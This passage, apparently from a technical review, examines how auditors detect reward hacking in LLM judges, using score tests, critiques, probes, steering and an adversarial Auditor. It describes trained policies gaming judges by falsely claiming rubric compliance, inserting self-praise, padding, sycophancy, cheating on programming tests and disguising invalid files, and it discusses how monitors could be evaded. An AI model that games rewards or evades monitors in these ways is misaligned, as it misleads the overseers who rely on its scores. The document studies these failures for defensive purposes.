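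A judge may mention length when shown its mistakes. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) prints a self-report by a judge that had given scores above the correct ones, in which it wrote that it had "leaned heavily on the raw length" of the answers. But the judge's task was to rate verbosity, and its instructions told it to count the length first, so the report doesn't show that a judge would admit to using length improperly. A judge that is supposed to ignore length would be a much better test.

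Critiques can also mention an influence in order to reject it. In one example from Lukassen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentions the claim that 90% of people prefer the worse answer, writes that popularity is "not a measure of accuracy" and picks the better one. Across the whole test, though, the claimed majority changed 6 in every 100 of this judge's verdicts beyond what chance would explain. Nobody has reported what its critiques contain in those cases. The researchers analysed only the verdicts, but they released the judges' answers, including the explanations, which could be used to study padding, tone and majorities.

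An auditor with access to the training judge can do the same on a small scale by saving the critiques from a feature test and checking whether "thorough" appears more often when padding raised the score than when it didn't.

### Testing the reward that trained the policy

Most of the experiments above tested judges that weren't being used to train a policy. To explain a particular run, an auditor has to use the judge, prompt and readout from that run, and examine the same number the policy received. A test that records only verdicts can miss changes in the judge's probabilities. In four of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the median typed decision model gave the same verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. If a developer used that probability as a reward, each of those changes would alter the reward the policy received.

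*OPD Before RL* (2026) examines rewards from a training run in which the policy increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had asked for. The judge could give such answers high scores. The researchers searched for these claims by keyword and had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers. They instructed it to give no credit for a claim alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as satisfied.

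This test changes the judge's instructions and leaves the policy's text intact, so it avoids rewriting artefacts. But requiring the judge to find quotations may make it stricter about everything. If flagged answers lose 3 points under the new instructions and answers without such claims lose 1, only about 2 of the 3 points are due to the claims, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. Deleting the claims and resubmitting the answers to the original judge would be a more direct test.

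A developer can also change the reward and train the policy again. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), the policy had to produce files such as spreadsheets and Word documents. Sometimes it saved plain text under a Word file extension, and a judge that saw only the text could still give partial credit. The researchers added a check that gives a reward of zero if the file is missing or malformed:

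reward = (1 if the file is valid, otherwise 0) × rubric score

Without the check, the reward for a small Gemma model collapsed after step 40 and the policy's choice of words became much more random, whereas with the check the reward rose steadily. The check clearly made training more stable. It is less clear that it prevented reward hacking in this run, because a policy that has found an exploit should get more reward, not less. Training twice also takes far more compute than scoring a few hundred edited answers, but it shows what a policy does with a feature, which a score difference can't. Two of the eight bonuses that researchers planted in CHERRL never led to reward hacking, although they were as large as the others.

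Stress tests reverse the procedure by making an answer worse and checking whether its score falls. *RubricRobustness* damages answers that a rubric judge has already scored by reversing the meaning of statements, removing parts, or adding off-topic text. Since the damage is deliberate, it's clear that quality fell. An auditor could delete the lisinopril warning from a good answer and check whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the auditor knows that the judge or its rubric fails to account for the warning, without having to guess which feature the policy will exploit as a result.

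### Searching for features nobody has suspected

A feature test can detect only the features somebody thought to test. Length and flattery are standard candidates, but nobody would have thought to test for an invented platform policy before reading the answers that contained one. Researchers have started to automate the search for features to test, and two recent systems draw candidate features from different sources.

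*BiasScope* (2026) collects a judge's wrong verdicts and the critiques the judge wrote to explain them. It finds that these critiques don't reveal enough, so it has the judge explain its mistaken reasoning at greater length to try to draw out more of the bias. A second model reads the results, proposes biases and merges the ones that overlap. The critiques only need to suggest features worth testing, so they don't have to be faithful. However, the method requires verdicts that are known to be wrong, and a training log doesn't mark those.

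*RewardExplainer* (2026) works on reward models that return only a number, so it generates the explanations itself. The researchers took 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, produced possible reasons for each preference, and filtered them with counterfactual tests, which check whether changing the supposed cause changes the preference. Six candidate biases remained, including redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language, and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Most people looking for biases would think to check length, but probably not numerical uncertainty. When the researchers used the six candidates to retrain three reward models, all three did better overall on two benchmarks of bias, which suggests that at least some of the candidates were real.

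An auditor who tests 100 harmless features at the 5% significance level can expect about five false alarms. Statistical corrections deal with that, but with enough data even a tiny effect passes them. Lukassen and colleagues found a significant excess in 81 of 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a test, even after correction. They called an effect a bias only if its whole confidence interval lay above 5 changed verdicts per 100, which left 43. An auditor needs a similar threshold, based on how many points a feature must add to the score before a policy is likely to learn it.

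Automated searches are also limited because a model, like the people who run the search, can propose only features it can describe. The wrong sums in Wang's arithmetic experiment had no common phrase or style that anyone could have added or removed. An auditor would have found them by checking the answers, and could then have tested the judge by correcting one digit and asking for a new score.

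## Reading the judge's internal activations

Training a probe requires only answers sorted into those that deserved their scores and those that didn't. Nobody has to describe a feature first, so the probe may detect a difference in the judge's activations that nobody could have put into words.

### Probes, steering and patching

Each of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers for every token. Auditors usually read the numbers for the last token before the score, because the judge computes its score from that point. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

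P(empty reassurance) = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of numbers, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant and σ the logistic function. Training adjusts the weights until the probability is high for the examples with empty reassurance and low for the rest.

*Steering* changes the judge's activations while it is running. The auditor picks a direction *v*, such as the average difference between the activations for answers with and without a feature, and adds some multiple of it at one layer:

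*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The remaining layers run as usual, and the auditor checks whether the score has changed. The auditor can instead erase the feature by subtracting the component of *h* along *v*.

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another. Suppose the judge gives an average score of 8 to an ibuprofen answer with the lisinopril warning and 5 to the same answer without it. The auditor runs the judge on the second answer but swaps in one layer's activations from the first, and the score rises to 7.1. Then

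effect = (patched − without) / (with − without) = (7.1 − 5) / (8 − 5) = 0.7

so the activations at that point are enough to restore 70% of the difference.

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, used patching to follow errors through two models trained to grade text, Themis and Prometheus. They planted small errors in news summaries, such as a wrong name or a wrong tense. In both judges, the error first registered in the earliest layers, at the wrong word. In Themis, layers 13 to 15 then carried the information to the end of the prompt, and the rating became readable around layer 26 of 32. Themis typically gave 2 out of 5 for a wrong name and 4 for a wrong tense. The study kept only pairs of summaries in which the error changed the rating, so its results don't cover the errors the judges missed, which matter more to an auditor investigating reward hacking.

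Probes, steering and patching can support three claims, which *Opening LLM Judges* keeps apart.

| Claim | For the late ibuprofen answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The information can be decoded | The judge's activations differ between answers with and without empty reassurance | A probe sorts new answers correctly |
| Changing it alters the verdict | Editing those activations raises or lowers the score | Steering or patching |
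| The judge used it in this decision | Reassurance accounts for some of the 9 points | Harder to establish |

An auditor wants to establish the third claim. Steering can't do this, because a strong intervention may put the judge into a state that no real answer would produce. Patching activations between two versions of the late answer, one with the reassurance and one without, comes closer because both sets of activations come from real answers.

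*Opening LLM Judges* supports the first two claims but does not settle the third. Its results also suggest that the first two are separate, because across 39 judges, how early an edit could change the verdict had almost no relation to how much a probe improved on the verdict (correlation 0.06).

### Information missing from the verdict

The main test in *Opening LLM Judges* uses the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the better answer in each pair looks worse. The other answer may be longer or more polished, but it doesn't do what the user asked. The researchers compared the verdicts of 50 open-weight judges with human labels, then trained a probe on each judge's activations and tested it on pairs held back from training.

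| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Judges' verdicts, averaged over both answer orders | 0.456 |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probe | 0.846 |
| Probe after removing surface features | 0.686 |
| The same, trained on shuffled labels | 0.507 |

The jump from 0.456 to 0.846 overstates how much information the verdicts left out. The probe learned from this benchmark's human labels, which the judges never saw. Those labels favour the shorter answer about 80% of the time, so a probe that measured only length would do nearly as well.

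To deal with this, the researchers measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and subtracted the part of the activations predictable from them. The probe still reached an accuracy of 0.686. Its accuracy fell to chance when the labels were shuffled, so the procedure itself wasn't producing the result. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 0.684 and the verdicts 0.482. The activations therefore contained some information about which answer was better that the verdicts didn't reflect, though a stylistic habit that the nine features don't capture could account for part of it.

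A judge can lose information in the last step, when it turns its judgment into the required format. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) give an example in which Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. By patching and switching off components in five open models, they found that rating and classifying share a group of components in the middle and later layers, while different components near the end produce the number or the word. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference between a good and a bad example. Auditors should therefore be careful about using yes-or-no questions to test a judge that outputs scores, because the final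 components that produce the answer may not be the ones that produced the reward.

### When a probe beats the verdict

Before training a probe, an auditor can compute what *Opening LLM Judges* calls the *surface-confound score*. The auditor trains a classifier on only the lengths of the two answers and measures how often it picks the one people preferred. A score near 0.5 means that length does not predict quality in that set of answers. The table shows six of the eight benchmarks.

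| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Averaged verdict | Probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.907 | +0.22 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.846 | +0.39 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.815 | 0.879 | +0.06 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.756 | +0.06 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.548 | 0.00 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.555 | −0.03 |

Across all eight, the rank correlation between the score and the gain is 0.90. The paper's rule of thumb is to read the activations when the score is at least 0.75, and otherwise to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and average the results.

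The correlation could also arise because probes can learn length from the activations. When the length-only classifier scores high on a benchmark, length predicts the labels, so a probe can gain there by learning length. On RewardBench 2, the length-only classifier even beats the probe, 0.96 to 0.907. The LLMBar result with surface features removed shows that length doesn't fully explain the probe's performance on that benchmark, but the gains in the table combine the effect of length with whatever else the probe detects.

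When the researchers gave each method 256 human labels from LLMBar, a small probe with one weight per layer raised agreement from 0.437 to 0.774, averaged over four judges. Lightweight fine-tuning of the same judges raised it to 0.881. A developer who has the labels and wants a better judge may therefore do better to fine-tune it. For an auditor, the probe has the advantage of leaving the judge as it was during the training run.

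Rubric scoring is closer to the medical runs described earlier, because the judge sees one answer at a time. The researchers predicted that probes wouldn't help here, since there is no comparison between two answers for length to affect. They tested this on two sets of answers in Indian languages that people had scored against rubrics, and the probes did no better than the judges' own scores. On one set, both the judges' scores and the probes' scores were almost uncorrelated with the human scores (−0.006 and 0.017).

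This is weak support for the prediction. The judges' scores were useless on these tasks too, with correlations near zero, so probes may have failed because the judges couldn't grade these answers at all. Each set also had only 80 human scores. *Opening LLM Judges* cites a contrary result by Peng Lai and colleagues (2025), who improved agreement with people on single answers by combining a judge's score predictions from several layers. Grading one answer at a time also doesn't prevent a judge from rewarding length.

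### Switching off position and length

To find out how surface features affect the verdict, the researchers edited the activations of 41 judges as they ran. Copying in activations from a run with the answers swapped could change the typical judge's verdict starting 58% of the way through its layers, but the verdict only became readable about 91% of the way through. An auditor who looked for the first layer where the verdict was readable would therefore place the decision too late.

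Position bias depended partly on a small number of *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens. Switching off the most influential ones reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias on others by 51%, so their effect isn't specific to one set of questions.

Length had a separate direction in the judge's activations. When the researchers erased the length information, their measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, but the judge's agreement with people didn't improve. Removing a bias stops it from influencing the verdict, but doesn't by itself make the judge better at identifying the better answer.

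An auditor could apply the same edit to the late ibuprofen answer. If erasing the length direction lowered its score from 9 to 7 and erasing a random direction left it at 9, the auditor would have good evidence that length affected the score, even if every critique had praised compassion. But the length direction might also carry information about how many topics an answer covers, because longer answers usually cover more. The auditor would have to check that erasing it doesn't lower the scores of short answers with good coverage.

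Direct logit attribution is a common shortcut, but it is risky here. It estimates each component's importance from its direct contribution to the output, without switching any components off. Its ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with the measured effects, because most of the influence passed through other components first.

### Seven cues that change a score

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied judges that score one answer at a time from 1 to 10. They took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and made favourable and unfavourable versions for each of seven cues. Four cues left the answer unchanged and added a note, for instance that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful or that GPT-2 had written it. The other three were small edits to length, tone or citations. Human raters checked the length and tone edits and found no loss of quality.

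Unfavourable cues lowered the average score of all seven judges, by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3 14B. Favourable cues mostly did little. For Llama 3.1 8B, a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered the score by about half a point. The exception was the note "This response has been carefully revised and professionally refined", which raised that model's score by almost 0.8. This result bears most directly on reward hacking because a policy can write such a sentence itself and training would reinforce it, as happened with self-praise in the CHERRL environment.

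The researchers then examined the activations of three open judges. For each cue, they collected the pairs in which the cue had changed the score by at least 2 points, and compared the activations of the two versions to find a direction. Adding that direction to Llama's activations while it processed an ordinary answer reproduced the cue's effect. The table shows the score changes in points, along with those for two controls of equal strength.

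| Unfavourable cue | Its own direction | Direction of another cue | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers disapproved | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| The author belongs to a disliked group | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| "Citation needed" marks | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

Steering along random directions didn't have the same effect, so the lower scores weren't just the result of a large disturbance. But part of the effect is general, because steering along the wrong cue's direction still had around 40% of the effect. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a steering result for one cue that the judge is responding only to that cue.

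Steering also worked in reverse, though only partly. For three cues, subtracting the direction closed 52% to 62% of the gap between the biased and original scores. Xu and colleagues conclude that the directions are sufficient to control biased scoring. They don't claim that cues normally affect the judge's scores through these directions, so their evidence, too, supports the second of the three claims but not the third.

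### Predicting unfair scores

Xu and colleagues also tested whether activations could predict failures, where the judge marks an answer down because of a cue. They measured success by *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen fair case. With three failures and four fair cases, there are 12 ways to pair a failure with a fair case. If the detector rates the failure higher in 10 of those pairs, the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

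| Detector | Benchmarks used in training | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple detector using the bias directions | 0.869 | 0.821 |
| Larger detector using many activation features | 0.902 | 0.751 |
| GPT-4o mini reading the answer | 0.638 | 0.624 |

The simple detector lost less on unseen benchmarks than the larger one, which had apparently learned details of the subjects it trained on.

The comparison with text does not show that activations beat critiques. GPT-4o mini received only the answer. There were no critiques to include, because the judge was instructed to output only a single integer. GPT-4o mini also had no training examples, while the activation detectors were trained on labelled failures of this judge. A classifier trained on the same failures with the answer, the score and a critique would be a much stronger text baseline, and it might catch many of these failures just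 by detecting the added notes.

The test is also limited in two ways as evidence about reward hacking. The detectors predicted unfairly low scores, whereas an exploit produces unfairly high ones. The unseen benchmarks covered new subjects but used the same seven kinds of cue as in training, so the test does not show whether the detectors would catch an exploit that nobody has thought of yet.

### An auditor trained against a hacker

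*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector designed for exploits that change as the policy trains. The reward model returns only a number and stays fixed. One model, the Hacker, learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A second, the Auditor, is a small neural network that uses the reward model's activations to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine. The Hacker also earns reward for answers that the Auditor mistakes for genuine ones, and the Auditor retrains on those answers when it misses too many.

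The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. For genuine answers, the researchers used ones that people had preferred in an existing dataset, after checking them against measures of task performance. Finding exploits among the Hacker's answers was harder, since some of its high-scoring answers were good. They chose them with a suspicion score:

*S* = (1 − *C*) × *G*

*G* is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. *C* measures how closely the shift in the judge's activations from the rejected answer to the Hacker's matches the direction of the shift from the rejected answer to the preferred one, with 1 meaning the same direction. Suppose the rejected answer scores 4, the preferred one 6 and the Hacker's 9, so *G* is 1.5. If *C* is 0.9, *S* is 0.15 and the answer seems to have improved in the usual way. If *C* is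 0.2, *S* is 1.2 and the answer becomes a training example of an exploit. The researchers therefore don't have to label exploits by hand, though they still need pairs of answers that people have compared.

Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative answers that all had high rewards.

| Method | Average for genuine answers | Average for exploits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
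| Reward | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 reading the answer | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Auditor reading activations | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The researchers had selected answers with similar rewards, so the reward could hardly have separated the groups. GPT-4 again saw only the answers, because this kind of reward model writes no critique.

The Auditor's AUC was 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for excessive length and 0.84 for cheating on programming tests. The paper also reports error rates between 4% and 9%, but a detector with those error rates would have an AUC of at least 0.85 for all three exploits. If both sets of figures are right, they must come from different answers. The reported AUCs are the safer guide to the Auditor's performance because they are less favorable.

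An Auditor trained on sycophancy could detect length exploits, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from test cheating was much worse, at 0.55 to 0.62, not far above guessing. Someone using an Auditor on a new exploit can't tell in advance which of these results to expect.

The researchers then used the Auditor in training by multiplying each reward by *A*^γ, where *A* is the Auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine and γ is 2 or 3. With γ = 2, an answer with an estimate of 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and one with an estimate of 0.2 keeps 4%. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

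| | Before training | Ordinary reward | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | Reward with Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Solutions that cheat on tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Scores for helpfulness and correct code stayed close to or above those from ordinary training, so the Auditor didn't reduce these exploits just by preventing the policy from learning. But the policy still cheated in almost a fifth of its programming solutions, compared with fewer than one in 25 before training.

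### What activations add to critiques

*Opening LLM Judges* compared activations with verdicts, and the other two main studies compared them with models that read only the answers. None of the three compared activations with critiques, so none of them is evidence that an auditor should skip the critiques.

These experiments do show that an auditor can find a driver the judge never mentions. The judges gave only scores, but their activations contained directions for length and several other cues, and steering confirmed that these could change a score. This method would be most useful with judges such as GPT-4o, whose critiques in *The Silent Judge* left out the dates that had changed its verdicts, but GPT-4o's weights aren't public.

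Studying an open model in the judge's place would be risky. Xu and colleagues compared the directions for three cues in Llama, Qwen and Gemma judges, on a scale where unrelated directions score about 0 and identical ones score 1. After aligning the models' activations as well as they could, they found similarities between 0.47 and 0.62. The judges seem to represent these cues in related ways, but a direction from one is only a rough guide to another.

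A developer that rents its judge usually still has the weights of its own policy. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a detector that reads the policy's activations as it generates text. Signs of reward hacking often appeared in the activations before they appeared in the output. The study used a single benchmark of reward hacking, and it warns that the detector may be less stable on other kinds of data. The detector also does not show why the judge gave the points.

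When a judge writes its critique before its score, the auditor has to choose when to read its activations. Just before the score, the activations already reflect the critique, so a probe there may detect little beyond what the judge has written. For the same reason, Xu, who studied judges facing conflicting evidence, warns that a near-zero probability for another verdict at that point doesn't mean the judge never considered it. Reading the activations before the critique begins would avoid this. An appendix to *Opening LLM Judges* lists a figure of about 0.80 for what seems to be the share of verdicts that judges had settled before writing their reasoning. If that is right, the early activations would often be informative, but the figure needs a fuller test before an auditor relies on it.

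The main expense of a probe is labeling its training data. *Opening LLM Judges* reports that a probe trained on LLMBar lost 0.29 in accuracy when applied to RewardBench 2, and that training on several datasets together gained only 0.03 on a held-out dataset. The auditor would therefore need people to label answers from the run under investigation. If a feature is easy to name and edit, such as a reassuring sentence, it is easier to delete it and rescore the answer, which also measures the feature's effect in points. Probes make more sense for features that are hard to edit, such as agreement with the user, and for checking a million answers, since the judge computes its activations anyway.

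A probe also can't detect an error that the judge's activations don't represent. In the arithmetic experiment where a judge accepted 31 as the sum of 5, 8 and 28, the activations may have contained some sign of the missing ten. They may also have contained none, in which case no amount of labelled data would help. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that their method can miss exploits that produce reward-model activations similar to those of genuine improvements.

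How long a probe stays reliable depends partly on how the developer uses it. If the developer only uses the probe for monitoring, the policy gains nothing by evading it, although the policy's answers may still drift away from the examples the probe learned from. Once the probe's output affects the reward, training reinforces any answer that gets past it. Beigi and colleagues keep their Auditor fixed at this stage, reasoning that it has already faced a Hacker that was trying to evade it. Their results support this for the training runs they measured, which involved the same three kinds of exploit. A longer run could give the policy time to find exploits that get past both the reward model and the Auditor. The training log would then show high rewards and no warnings, so someone would still have to read the answers to find the exploits.
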